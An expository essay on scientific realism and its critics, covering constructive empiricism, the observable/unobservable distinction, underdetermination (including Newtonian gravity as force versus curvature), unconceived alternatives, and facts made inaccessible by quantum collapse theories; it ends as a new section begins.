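# Underdetermined theories and inaccessible facts: two limits on knowledge of unobservable structure

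## Realism, observation and the kinds of unobservable thing

Scientific theories describe things that nobody can see or touch, such as electrons, gravitational fields and the geometry of space. Scientists learn about these things by inference from what they can observe, and this inference can fail in two ways. Sometimes several theories predict the same observations, so the evidence does not settle which to believe. Philosophers call this underdetermination. At other times, a single theory describes a fact but also implies that no observation will reveal it, which makes the fact inaccessible.

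The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss allegedly measured the angles of a triangle between three mountaintops to test whether physical space is Euclidean, meaning that the angles of any triangle add up to 180 degrees. Suppose he measured a total of 180 degrees. The geometry of space would still be underdetermined, because two theories could explain the result. In one, space is Euclidean and light travels in straight lines. In the other, space has the geometry of a sphere, where the angles add up to more than 180 degrees, and a force bends light just enough to hide the excess. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* recounts that the French mathematician Henri Poincaré concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which geometry is true, and that we choose one by convention. Realists think that space has a definite geometry whether or not anyone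 can discover it.

Quantum physics provides the contrasting example. In some versions of quantum mechanics, particles of matter undergo random events called collapses, and the laws of those theories imply that no instrument can reliably detect whether a given particle has just undergone one. This limit does not depend on there being a rival theory, since even a physicist who fully believed the collapse theory would have no way of finding out.

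### Scientific realism and the argument from success

Scientific realism is the view that successful theories give us knowledge of unobservable things as well as observable ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* divides it into three claims. The first is that there is a world that does not depend on anyone's mind. The second is that we should read theories literally, so that a sentence about electrons is true or false depending on what electrons are like. The third is that theories, read this way, give us knowledge of that world.

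Each claim has opponents. Idealists deny that a mind-independent world exists. Traditional instrumentalists accept that it exists but treat sentences about electrons as tools for predicting observations, neither true nor false. Sceptics accept that the world exists and read scientific theories literally, but doubt that science amounts to knowledge.

Realists usually restrict the claim about knowledge to theories that have survived serious testing, preferably ones that have predicted something new, and they say only that such theories are approximately true. Many restrict it further, to the parts of a theory that the evidence supports. So a realist can be confident that electrons exist and carry a certain charge, while allowing that there are some facts about electrons that no one can know.

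The main argument for realism starts from the success of science. Our best theories yield very accurate predictions, and engineers use them to build working devices. If the theories were far from the truth, this would be astonishing luck. Hilary Putnam wrote that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle", a line that gave the argument its name. The American philosopher Grover Maxwell had already argued much the same in *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* in 1962. He imagined a machine that takes in data and produces every correct prediction anyone could want. He thought scientists who had the machine would still need to explain why it worked, and that the explanation would likely involve causes nobody had observed.

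The argument has well-known weak points. One objection is that theories, like organisms, die out when they are unsuccessful, so it is no surprise that the surviving ones are successful. This explains why surviving theories do well as a group, but it does not obviously explain why a particular theory gets a new prediction right, which realists also want explained.

Another objection concerns base rates. Suppose a medical test never misses a disease but also comes out positive for one healthy person in ten. If one person in a thousand has the disease, about a hundred healthy people will test positive for every sick one, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Success is supposed to work like a positive test for truth, but nobody knows how common true theories are among all the theories that might have been successful. The philosopher John Worrall has replied that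 this objection misrepresents the argument by forcing it into a probabilistic form. In *A Metaphysics for Scientific Realism*, Chakravartty defends realism but still calls the argument surprisingly poor. He points out that an inference to the best explanation reaches the truth only if the truth is among the explanations considered and the features that make an explanation attractive also make it likely to be true.

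In Gauss's case, the Euclidean and spherical theories predict the same angles. They are therefore equally successful, so success cannot be a reason to believe one over the other.

### Constructive empiricism

Bas van Fraassen set out constructive empiricism, the best-known modern alternative to realism, in *The Scientific Image* (1980). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, constructive empiricists hold that science aims at empirically adequate theories, and that to accept a theory is to believe only that it is empirically adequate. Roughly, a theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true.

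Van Fraassen also gave a more exact account. He treats a theory as a family of possibilities, each a complete way things could be that the theory allows. A possibility can be written ⟨D, R₁, …, Rₙ⟩, where D is the set of things in it and each R is a property of those things or a relation among them. Removing everything unobservable from D, and trimming each R to match, leaves the observable part of that possibility. If a theory covers both billiard balls and molecules, this step removes the molecules but keeps the balls. The theory is empirically adequate if all the actual observable phenomena, including future ones and ones nobody will ever observe, fit into the observable part of at least one of its possibilities.

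Unlike the instrumentalists, van Fraassen reads theories literally. He takes "There are electrons" to mean that there are electrons, which is either true or false. A constructive empiricist can use the sentence to design experiments and explain things without believing it. The view also permits belief in electrons, but van Fraassen holds that science does not require it.

*Constructive Empiricism Now* (van Fraassen 2001) uses light as an example. The physicist Arthur Zajonc built a tabletop apparatus in which a lamp shines into a box without illuminating the walls or anything inside. Anyone looking through the viewport sees complete blackness until a lever moves an object into the beam and the object lights up. People therefore see illuminated things but not the light itself. The ancient Greeks already disagreed about whether light was a stream of tiny particles or a state of the medium between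 the eye and the object. Someone could have accepted all their observations while suspending judgement on whether light was a thing at all.

Van Fraassen's main argument for believing only that a theory is empirically adequate is that this is a weaker claim than that the theory is true. Belief in a theory's adequacy already goes far beyond the data, and taking that risk is no reason to take the bigger one of believing the theory is true. The argument depends on a usable distinction between what is observable and what is not.

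### Maxwell's argument that observability is a matter of degree

Maxwell had attacked that distinction eighteen years earlier, in arguing against the instrumentalists. Someone can look at an object through a vacuum, a windowpane, spectacles, binoculars, a low-power microscope or a high-power one, and each step differs only slightly from the one before. If observation requires the naked eye, someone looking through a closed window only infers that it is raining, and has to open the window to observe it. If spectacles are allowed, it is hard to say why a weak microscope should not be.

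Maxwell found a similar series in chemistry. Molecules range from hydrogen, through fatty acids and proteins, to diamonds and lumps of plastic, which are single molecules large enough to pick up. He thought it absurd to ask whether a protein exists a little less than a diamond does. He concluded that where the line falls between observable and unobservable is an accident of human physiology, current knowledge and available instruments, and has no bearing on what exists.

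Van Fraassen replies that a vague distinction can still be real. Some men are bald, even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. "Observable" is a useful term as long as there are clear cases on either side, such as trees, which are observable, and electrons, which are not. He also rejects the conclusion Maxwell was attacking, that unobservable things do not exist. Electrons may well exist, and flying horses do not, although they would be observable if they did. The distinction is meant to guide belief, and it depends on what human beings can actually observe, so where it falls is a question for the sciences of perception.

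This seems to answer the objection from vagueness, but it is less clear that it answers a later objection by Paul Churchland. The moons of Jupiter count as observable because a person who travelled there would see them, while a virus does not because no one can shrink enough to see it. But it is only a contingent fact that humans can change their location and not their size, and Churchland could not see why it should matter so much. Van Fraassen answered in 1985 that experience is our only legitimate source of information about the world, so the limits of experience ought to matter to belief. By 2002 he was questioning that statement himself.

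The disagreement is most concrete in the case of microscopes. Ian Hacking described a machine that makes grids of one shape at smaller and smaller sizes, until they are too small to see. Under several kinds of microscope, which work by unrelated physical processes, the tiny grids show the same shape as the visible ones. Hacking thought it unreasonable to put this down to coincidence. Van Fraassen replied that to describe the machine as having made a tiny grid is to assume the point at issue. He argues that a reflection of a tree in water is different, since we can also look at the tree and check how tree, reflection and viewer line up. With a microscope, we can only postulate the object that the image is supposed to show. This position is consistent, but a constructive empiricist must accept leaving the agreement between several independent methods unexplained.

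### Unobserved, lost, detectable and undetectable

Chakravartty divides unobservable things into those that instruments can detect and those that nothing can detect. Observable things need a division too, since something can be observable and still be inaccessible to us.

Some observable things are merely unobserved. Maxwell's example was his Aunt Mamie in California, whom he had never seen. An example for humanity as a whole is a stone on the deep ocean floor. Gideon Rosen pointed out that such things pose a problem for constructive empiricists, because the evidence collected so far fits two hypotheses equally well: that a theory is right about everything observable, and that it is right only about what people have observed so far. Van Fraassen and Bradley Monton reply that a science that aimed only to be right about what people have already observed would have no reason to try new experiments.

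Other things were once observable but no longer are. Suppose a species of bird died out before anyone recorded its song. A person in the right forest at the right time would have heard it. The song is inaccessible today because its traces happened to disperse, not because a law of nature made it unhearable. A description could still turn up in an old traveller's notebook.

The electron is unobservable but detectable. It leaves a track of droplets in a cloud chamber, and Robert Millikan's oil-drop experiment yielded a value for its charge. Realists say Millikan discovered something about electrons. Van Fraassen says Millikan filled in a number that atomic theory had left blank, by finding a regularity among observable things. Both descriptions fit what Millikan did in the laboratory. Critics of van Fraassen ask why we may infer the presence of mice from droppings in the kitchen but not the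 presence of electrons from tracks in a cloud chamber.

The collapses in the opening example are undetectable because the laws of the theory that describes them rule out detection. This differs from being undetectable for lack of equipment. Ancient astronomers, for example, believed that the planets were fixed to transparent crystalline spheres. Chakravartty doubts that anyone could have built an instrument to detect those spheres, had they existed, before the age of satellites. But astronomical theory did not rule out detecting them, and a spacecraft would have done so by colliding with one.

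### What "in principle" can mean

People often call things unobservable "in principle", a phrase that covers several quite different obstacles. Maxwell made fun of it with a story about Jones, a scientist who lived before the microscope and explained infectious disease with tiny creatures he called "crobes". Philosophers of the day objected that crobes were too small to see, and hence unobservable in principle. The invention of the microscope then made it possible to see them, which was consistent with Jones's theory, since it had implied only that they were invisible to the naked eye.

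The strictest obstacle to observation is logical. Under any laws of physics, nobody can watch an event that nobody watches. Very few things are unobservable in this sense, and Maxwell argued that electrons are not among them. He imagined new particles that interact with electrons too weakly to disturb them, and a drug that gives people a new sense that works through those particles. This would require changes to quantum theory, and Maxwell thought it wildly improbable, but he found no contradiction in it.

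The laws of nature are a weaker obstacle to observation than logic. Maxwell thought that most philosophers who called something "unobservable in principle" meant that the theory that posits it, together with a theory of human perception, entails that no one can observe it. Such a claim is only as secure as the theory behind it. If physicists revise the laws, the new laws may no longer rule out observing the thing.

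An observer's position can also put facts out of reach. In a universe that expands fast enough, light that leaves a sufficiently distant galaxy today will never reach Earth, so people here will never learn what is happening there now. An astronomer in that galaxy could observe it. The limit depends partly on physical laws, which fix the speed of light and the rate of expansion, but those laws make the facts inaccessible only to observers in some positions.

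A fact is inaccessible to an observer if, under the laws of the theory describing it, no investigation open to that observer could reveal it. Investigation includes the use of any instrument, so the electron's charge is accessible even though the electron is unobservable. By van Fraassen's rough test, something is observable if we would observe it if it were present to us in suitable circumstances. A distant galaxy passes this test, but what is happening in it today is inaccessible from Earth. The song of an extinct bird is not inaccessible in this sense, because no law prevented it from leaving a record.

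The definition concerns facts, whereas Maxwell's argument mostly concerned things. Votsis points out in *Grounded Empiricism* that van Fraassen himself applies "observable" to events, facts and quantities as well as to objects. The wider usage matters because a thing can be easy to detect while some fact about it is not. Laboratories routinely detect particles, but if one of the collapse theories is true, no laboratory can reliably establish whether a given particle has just undergone a collapse. A constructive empiricist can use such a theory and suspend judgement on whether collapses happen. A realist who believes the theory has to accept both that they happen and that some of the facts about them will stay hidden.

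## Theories that no observation can tell apart

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces the subject with a shopper who spends $10 on apples, which cost $1 each, and oranges, which cost $2. The total rules out six oranges, but it does not settle whether she bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. Looking in her bag would settle the question. In the cases that bear on realism, further observation might never do so.

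### Which assumption to blame

Philosophers use the word "underdetermination" for two different problems, both of which the French physicist Pierre Duhem described in the early twentieth century. The better known one concerns failed predictions. A hypothesis predicts nothing by itself, so scientists have to combine it with other assumptions, such as assumptions about how their instruments work. When the prediction fails, they can deduce only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false.

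Duhem's main example was an experiment in which Léon Foucault compared the speed of light in air and in water. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that it travels faster in water, while the wave theory implied that it travels slower. Foucault's result favoured the wave theory. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, the experiment itself produced only a greenish spot of light to the right of a whitish one. Inferring the speeds from the spots required a good deal of optical theory, and deriving a speed from the particle theory required more. Duhem thought that physicists who were committed enough to the particle theory could have kept it and revised other assumptions instead.

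Astronomers faced this choice twice with Newton's theory of gravity. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they kept the theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, Urbain Le Verrier, who had helped predict Neptune, proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Nobody found it, and Mercury's orbit went unexplained until Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers could not have determined by logic alone that assuming an unknown planet would work for Uranus but not for Mercury.

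Duhem relied on the "good sense" of scientists to settle such cases. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the particle theory for years by adjusting it, and gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Duhem thought that Biot could have continued without violating logic, but that doing so would have been unreasonable. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the problem from physics to all knowledge. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street but sees none can give up the belief, or decide that she is on a different street or even hallucinating. Quine concluded that a person can keep any belief, whatever happens, by changing enough of the others.

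Larry Laudan objected in 1990 that although people are psychologically able to cling to any belief, as Quine claimed, nobody has shown that it is always reasonable to do so. Quine's defenders answer that standards of reasonableness are themselves beliefs, equally open to revision. This reply makes Quine's position consistent, but it doesn't show that every revision is as good as every other.

Someone who knows enough about how a theory and an auxiliary assumption are related can also work out what a failed prediction means for each of them, not only for the combination. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, cites Wesley Salmon's result that a failed prediction can make both the theory and the assumption more probable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that both are true, a 30% chance that both are false, a 30% chance that only the theory is true and a 30% chance that only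 the assumption is. Each then has a 40% chance of being true. Suppose also that the prediction succeeds if both are true or both are false, and fails otherwise. If it fails, exactly one of the two is true, and it is equally likely to be either, so the probability of each rises to 50%.

Duhem's other problem, the one that threatens realism, is that when a theory passes a test, rival theories might pass it too. Duhem wrote that even if Foucault had refuted the particle theory outright, this would not have proved that light is a wave, because light might be something nobody had imagined. Solving either of Duhem's problems would not solve the other. A scientist who knew exactly which assumption to blame for every failure could still have several theories that fit all the results.

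### Fitting the data and being empirically equivalent

Underdetermination is transient if further evidence could settle which theory to believe, and permanent if none could. Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, gives the years before 1919 as an example of a transient case. Newton's theory with the hypothetical planet Vulcan and Einstein's theory without it both accounted for Mercury's orbit. But they gave different figures for how far the Sun's gravity should shift the apparent positions of stars, and Arthur Eddington's measurements during a 1919 eclipse matched Einstein's.

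*Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence* (Worrall 2009) distinguishes data equivalence from empirical equivalence. Theories are data equivalent if they fit the same data. They are empirically equivalent only if they share every consequence that can be stated in purely observational terms, including untested ones. The two theories of Mercury's orbit were roughly data equivalent before the eclipse, but they were never empirically equivalent, since one of them implied that a planet could be seen near the Sun.

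Data equivalence is easy to achieve. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points on a graph, and each new point rules out infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others. Worrall credits Duhem with showing that a scientist can always construct a data equivalent rival to an accepted theory, but sees no reason to think that such a rival is equally well supported. Empirical equivalence is much harder to achieve. In Worrall's view, two theories that share all their observational consequences must also agree on many claims that are clearly theoretical.

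Tulodziecki thinks the contrast between transient and permanent cases is less useful than it looks, because a determined defender of a losing theory can repair it after each defeat so that it always fits the data collected so far, and the tie never ends. This is true, but the repairs produce a series of different theories. Each made a prediction that failed, and its successor matched the data only because someone had adjusted it afterwards. There need never be two theories that agree about everything observable.

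Two theories can be observationally equivalent in a weaker or a stronger sense. In *Why the quantum?*, Bub calls two theories weakly equivalent in a given world if no evidence available in that world favors one over the other. They are strongly equivalent if this holds in every possible world, where an accepted physical theory determines which worlds are possible. Suppose two theories disagree only about how a certain alloy behaves, and the alloy never forms anywhere in our universe's history. The theories are weakly equivalent in our world. But if the accepted laws of physics allow the alloy to form, there are possible worlds in which someone tests it, so the theories are not strongly equivalent. A judgment of strong equivalence relies on the accepted theory being right, so physicists have to reassess it if they replace that theory.

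### Gravity as a force and gravity as curvature

Newton's theory of gravity provides one of the few serious examples of empirically equivalent theories. In its usual version, spacetime is flat and gravity is a force. Matter with density ρ gives rise to a gravitational potential φ, which is a number at each point of space, according to Poisson's equation:

∇²φ = 4πρ

The left side is the sum of the second derivatives of φ in the three directions of space, and the units make Newton's gravitational constant equal to 1. A body that feels no other force accelerates towards lower potential. If xⁱ stands for each of its three position coordinates in turn, then

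d²xⁱ/dt² = −∂φ/∂xⁱ

The body's mass does not appear in this equation, so bodies of every mass fall in the same way.

In the 1920s Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs constructed a version of Newtonian gravity with no gravitational force. Matter curves spacetime, and a falling body follows a geodesic, the straightest path available in curved spacetime. The idea comes from general relativity, but the theory is still Newtonian in that everyone shares a single time and space at any one moment is Euclidean. The curvature affects which motions through time count as straight.

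To see why the predictions agree, take any situation that the force theory allows. At each point of spacetime, three numbers Γⁱ will determine which paths are geodesics, and with time as the parameter the equation for a geodesic is

d²xⁱ/dt² + Γⁱ = 0

If Γⁱ equals ∂φ/∂xⁱ, the equation becomes the force law with one term moved to the other side, so a body falls along the same path in both theories. Matter is also the source of gravity in both. The relevant component of the curvature is ∇²φ, which equals 4πρ by Poisson's equation, so the density of matter determines the curvature.

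The theories disagree about whether a falling stone accelerates. In the force theory, a stone resting on a table does not accelerate, because the table pushes up as hard as gravity pulls down, and a dropped stone accelerates at about 9.8 metres per second squared. In the curvature theory, the dropped stone does not accelerate, and the table constantly pushes the resting stone off its straightest path. Both theories predict that the dropped stone falls about 4.9 metres in the first second.

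Weatherall's *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?* (2014) sets out the general result, which Andrzej Trautman published in 1965. Each situation the force theory allows corresponds to exactly one that the curvature theory allows, with the same matter and the same paths for freely falling bodies. One can also translate back if the curvature meets two further conditions, which Weatherall adds to the curvature theory.

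However, a description in the curvature theory can be translated back into the force theory in more than one way. If we add a gravitational field that has the same strength and direction everywhere, and compensate by changing which motions count as unaccelerated, every body still follows the same path. This changes the force theory's description but not the curvature theory's, because curvature depends only on how gravity varies from place to place.

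Clark Glymour concluded that the two theories are not equivalent in content, even though they agree about all the motions. Weatherall replies that electromagnetism shows the same mismatch. Physicists can describe an electromagnetic field directly or through a potential from which they calculate the field, and many potentials give the same field. They usually regard these as two ways of writing one theory, because they do not think the choice of potential corresponds to anything physical. Weatherall argues that the force theory and the curvature theory are equivalent if Newtonians take the same attitude to a uniform gravitational field, but not if they insist that each choice of field describes a different situation.

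### Recipes for making rivals

Cartan and Friedrichs had to do some mathematics to find their rival theory, and few theories have a rival like it. André Kukla thought that showing that every theory has empirically equivalent rivals required a recipe for producing them from any theory. In his simplest rival to a theory T, everything T implies about observable things is true, but T itself is false. In another, the world follows T whenever someone is observing it and different laws the rest of the time. In a third, powerful beings manipulate our experience to make T appear true. Kukla also imagined an exact copy of our universe that depends on a machine, which its makers occasionally switch off for maintenance.

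The simplest recipe, applied to Newton's theory, yields the claim that planets and stones move exactly as they would if there were a gravitational force, but that the theory of the force is false. Nobody could calculate an orbit from this claim without using Newton's theory. The curvature theory, by contrast, has its own law connecting matter to geometry, so a physicist who had never heard of gravitational forces could use it to predict where Mars will be next year.

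### The argument against realism

The argument from underdetermination has two premises. The first is that every theory has rivals that are empirically equivalent to it but incompatible with it. The second is that all possible evidence supports empirically equivalent theories equally well. The conclusion is that no evidence can justify us in believing what a theory implies about unobservable things.

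According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Fraassen's constructive empiricism does not depend on this argument, though people often attribute it to him. His case for believing only that a theory is empirically adequate would be the same if the theory had no rivals.

The argument also proves less than it seems to if the rivals resemble each other. The force theory and the curvature theory disagree about whether gravity is a force, but they agree that matter has a density at every point, that there is a single time for everyone and that gravity affects all bodies alike. Our inability to decide between them by observation gives us no reason to doubt these shared claims, including what they imply about matter too small or too distant to see. To cast doubt on everything a theory implies about unobservable things, the argument would need rivals that disagree with the theory about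 all those things. Kukla's recipes guarantee such disagreement, so this broader doubt depends on whether the recipes produce serious rivals.

### Does every theory have a rival?

Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked both premises in 1991. They disputed the claim that every theory has an empirically equivalent rival by arguing that no finding of equivalence is secure. New instruments change what counts as observable, and as knowledge grows, scientists revise the auxiliary assumptions they need to derive predictions from a theory. Two theories that make the same predictions today may therefore make different ones later.

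Two theories can seem impossible to tell apart because people are looking for the difference in the wrong place, as the history of atoms shows. Around 1900, thermodynamics described heat without mentioning molecules, while the kinetic theory explained heat as their motion. The kinetic theory implied that the laws of thermodynamics have exceptions, but the exceptions that came to mind were extremely rare. Einstein then worked out that molecular collisions should visibly jostle small particles suspended in a liquid, and Jean Perrin's experiments confirmed it, which showed that the two theories had never been strictly equivalent. In 1952 the physicist David Bohm compared differences between his own theory and standard quantum mechanics to the chance that a kettle on a fire will freeze. Norton remarks that someone could have used the same comparison to dismiss any test of the kinetic theory.

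Defenders of the argument can reply by comparing total systems of belief instead of individual theories. Each system would contain a theory of light, for example, together with every auxiliary assumption anyone needs. Hoefer and Rosenberg (1994), in *Empirical Equivalence, Underdetermination, and Systems of the World*, argue that underdetermination is properly a claim about such global systems, unlike Duhem's problem, which is about testing hypotheses. Revising the auxiliary assumptions would produce a different system, so Laudan and Leplin's argument does not apply. But no one has ever written down a total system of belief, let alone two, and short examples from mechanics do little to show that such systems come in equivalent pairs.

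A more modest answer is that a theory needs only to have some equivalent rival at any given time, not always the same one. New evidence can then decide between any particular pair of rivals. But this answer requires a reason to expect a new equivalent rival each time that happens, and the examples do not provide one.

The recipes do guarantee that every theory has rivals, but the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that they raise doubts about far more than science. In his view, Kukla's rivals are versions of Descartes's evil demon, who deceives us about everything. If the possibility of such a deceiver is a reason to doubt that there are electrons, it is equally a reason to doubt that there are trees. A constructive empiricist, who believes in trees, therefore cannot use it against electrons alone. Tulodziecki sees a general trade-off: a proof that covers every theory in advance also applies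 to all other knowledge, so a challenge to science in particular has to rely on examples found one at a time.

Stanford gives almost as little weight to rivals that philosophers make by adding an undetectable detail to a theory. In van Fraassen's example, the rival versions assign different constant velocities to the whole universe. Stanford would leave the velocity out. Someone who believed the wrong version would still be right about nearly everything else.

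Without the recipes, the premise rests on a few cases, nearly all from mathematical physics. Like many realists, Philip Kitcher asked critics to produce a rival first and let realists judge whether it was serious. John Earman thought this too relaxed. He gave two examples he considered serious: gravity as curvature, and a pair of universes that differ in their overall shape. He said that perhaps "only a lack of imagination on our part" keeps us from seeing similar cases everywhere.

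Earman also denied that the worry is ordinary scepticism. He asked when people who update their beliefs by the rules of probability would reach the truth as evidence accumulates. He found special grounds for concern about hypotheses stated in a richer vocabulary than the evidence, as hypotheses about unobservable things usually are. These grounds do not apply in the same way to inferences about observable things that no one happens to have observed. This asymmetry seems real to me, but it shows only that inference to unobservable things can fail even where other inference works, not how often it does. Earman admitted that he had not shown how far the problem extends.

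### Do equivalent theories have equal support?

Probability theory makes it clearer what the premise about equal support could mean. For theories A and B and evidence E,

P(A|E) / P(B|E) = [P(E|A) / P(E|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The left side is the ratio of the theories' probabilities once the evidence is in. If A and B give every possible observation the same probability, the fraction in the first brackets is always 1, so the ratio never changes. Someone who starts out thinking A is three times as probable as B will still think so whatever they observe. Evidence therefore cannot decide between the theories, but one may still be more believable because it was far more probable from the start. The argument against realism works only if they are equally believable, or close to it.

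Norton traces the premise to a crude account of evidence, on which an observation equally supports every theory that entails it. Few philosophers who study evidence accept this account. It implies that evidence for a theory gives the same support to that theory combined with any other claim, however silly.

Norton's example is the idea that the world came into existence in 4004 BC, complete with fossils. This story has the same observable consequences as ordinary geology. But nothing about the fossils supports 4004 BC over 8008 BC or last Tuesday, whereas geologists can use them to date the eras of an ancient Earth. The story fits the fossils perfectly only because someone wrote them into it. It is one of countless possible stories of a recent creation, with different dates and fossils, so its prior probability is tiny.

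According to Norton, most accounts of evidence leave open whether evidence singles out one theory. This is enough to block a general argument that it never can, though he does not claim that it always does.

Another reason Laudan and Leplin rejected equal support is that evidence can support a hypothesis that does not entail it. The theory of continental drift implies both that regions of the Earth once had different climates and that old rocks should be magnetised in directions that do not match today's magnetic pole. Geologists found such rocks, which support the theory and so indirectly support the claim about climate, although that claim implies nothing about magnetism. In the same way, one of two equivalent theories might gain support because it follows from a broader, well-supported theory while the other does not.

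Samir Okasha objected that this reasoning combines two principles that cannot both hold without restriction. The first lets evidence support a broader theory, and the second lets that support pass to the theory's other consequences. If both always held, observing black ravens would support the theory that ravens are black and the Moon is made of cheese, and so would support the claim about the Moon. Laudan and Leplin therefore need to say how continental drift differs from an arbitrary conjunction. A natural answer is that drift explains both the climates and the magnetism, but their argument then relies on explanation as well as entailment.

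Indirect support also becomes harder to find as the theories grow, because it comes from evidence and broader theories outside the pair being compared. Two total systems of belief cover everything, so neither can have such support. If two such systems gave the same probability to every observation, a realist who preferred one would have to appeal to theoretical virtues, such as simplicity or explanatory power. Realists usually hold that these virtues make a theory more likely to be true, while van Fraassen holds that they only make it more useful. Tulodziecki doubts that virtues will often break ties between serious scientific rivals, because theories become serious rivals partly by having such virtues.

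Bub defends a narrower principle than equal support. He allows that it can be rational to believe a theory over an empirically equivalent rival. But he thinks that if we accept a theory which implies that no evidence could ever favour one way of extending it over another, it is irrational to believe any of the extensions. He applies this to theories that add unobservable detail to quantum mechanics, and contrasts them with atomic theory, which he thinks became credible when Perrin's experiments made it possible to count molecules. A realist who thinks that explanatory power is evidence of truth will reject the principle, but its advantage is that it doesn't rely on demons or on every theory having rivals.

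### One theory written twice

Two apparent rivals may be the same theory. If every physicist agreed to exchange the words "electron" and "molecule", textbooks would look very different, but the theories in them would be the same. Norton suspects that most familiar examples of empirical equivalence are more sophisticated cases of this.

He argues that the pairs of theories philosophers can prove to be observationally equivalent are the pairs most likely to be versions of a single theory. A theory has infinitely many observable consequences, and normally the only manageable way to describe them all is through the theory's unobservable structure. A short proof that two theories share all their observable consequences therefore has to match the structure of one to the structure of the other. If the structures match completely, the two are probably the same theory in different words. If one has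 extra structure, the other makes the same predictions without it, which suggests that the extra structure represents nothing physical.

The two versions of Newtonian gravity fit this description well. Moving one term across an equation is enough to prove that they agree. Only the force theory includes a fixed standard of unaccelerated motion that holds even where there is gravity, and Norton reports that physicists now usually regard this standard as superfluous.

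*Classical General Relativity* gives an independent reason for doing so, which is that the curvature version removes an old difficulty about an infinite universe filled evenly with matter. In such a universe no point is special, yet Poisson's equation has no solution in which the force is zero everywhere. In the simplest solutions, everything falls towards a centre, which can be any point. Moving the centre amounts to adding a uniform gravitational field, which doesn't change the curvature, so the curvature theory can describe this universe without choosing a centre.

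Norton treats Kukla's rivals differently, because the part of the theory they reject is not superfluous. Both the theory and its rival need it to generate their predictions. Norton calls rejecting it "gratuitous impoverishment" and compares it to burying one's head in the sand.

Earman and Norton thus draw opposite lessons from the same example, and the mathematics is consistent with both. Norton grants that nothing forces anyone to treat equivalent theories as one. Realists, moreover, read theories literally, and on that reading one theory implies that spacetime is flat and the other that it is curved. A realist who calls them a single theory must deny that at least some of these sentences mean what they appear to mean. Poincaré did this with the geometry of space, and it led him to say that there was no fact to discover.

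The argument's own reasoning also limits it to rivals whose equivalence someone can prove briefly. If there are equivalent theories with nothing in common, anyone would be unlikely to find a short proof of their equivalence, and they would never appear in the literature. Norton has shown that the known examples are weak evidence for rivals in general, but he has not shown that there are none.

### Unconceived alternatives

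Kyle Stanford rejects the general case for empirically equivalent rivals, but argues that critics of realism do not need them. It is enough that, whenever scientists consider whether to believe a theory, there is probably another, fundamentally different one that the evidence so far supports about as well. Future evidence might distinguish the two, but if there is always a new rival of this kind, scientists can never safely believe a theory when they have to decide.

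Stanford accepts that our best theories are much better supported than any competitor scientists have thought of, but he is concerned about the competitors nobody has thought of. John Stuart Mill wrote in the nineteenth century that there might be a thousand hypotheses that our minds are "unfitted to conceive". Stanford offers evidence for this possibility from the history of science. Mechanics passed from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then to Newton's and then to present-day theories. At each stage, he argues, the evidence that supported the accepted theory also supported the later one, which no one had yet imagined. In 1750, for example, general relativity had not occurred to anyone. Stanford finds the same pattern in many fields and infers that the evidence for our current theories probably also supports theories we have not imagined.

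Stanford's argument answers Kitcher's demand for an actual rival. If scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives, our inability to name one today is poor evidence that there are none. The argument also avoids the charge of scepticism, since the alternatives in Stanford's examples were real scientific theories that later won acceptance.

Chakravartty, Michael Devitt and several others have criticised the argument. Its force depends largely on how much the alternatives differ from the current theory. Realists who believe only the best-supported parts of a theory can point out that much of a theory survives each change. Newton's equations still give nearly correct orbits for most planets, and general relativity explains why. If the next theory keeps most of what the evidence supports in the current one, failing to imagine it does little harm. But it is difficult to identify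 the lasting parts in advance. Nineteenth-century physicists thought the ether, the medium in which light waves were supposed to travel, was among the most secure parts of their theory of light, and their successors discarded it.

Realists can also question whether the past is a fair sample. There are far more scientists now than in Newton's time, with better instruments and statistical methods, and they may be better at finding alternative theories. Scientists in 1850 could have said much the same, though this does not show that it is false today. The record may also differ between fields. Repeated upheavals in fundamental physics are a reason for caution about the next theory of gravity, but a weaker reason to doubt that blood circulates or that water contains hydrogen.

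Stanford describes his evidence as fallible, and his conclusion is more limited than that of the argument from empirical equivalence. The alternatives he has in mind differ from current theories in some of their predictions, so once someone thinks of one, an experiment may test it. His argument gives reason to doubt some current beliefs about unobservable things, but it does not imply that any fact about those things is permanently inaccessible.

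## Facts that a theory itself puts beyond observation

Cowan and Tumulka (2014), in *Epistemology of Wave Function Collapse in Quantum Physics*, say there is a limitation to knowledge when a fact is inaccessible to everyone, whatever their technology. They add that nobody could even guess such a fact with much chance of being right.

Chaos is not a limitation in this sense. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measuring today's conditions grow until the forecast is useless. If the errors double every day, halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by one day. Forecasters soon reach practical limits, but no law of classical physics stops them from measuring more accurately and computing for longer.

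A limit on measurement leaves us ignorant of a fact only if that fact exists. According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, no experiment can determine both the position and the momentum of a particle exactly. In pilot-wave theory, every particle has an exact position and velocity at all times, so the principle limits what anyone can know about them. In collapse theories, a particle has no exact position or momentum to know until an experiment produces one.

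### Two ways to prepare electrons

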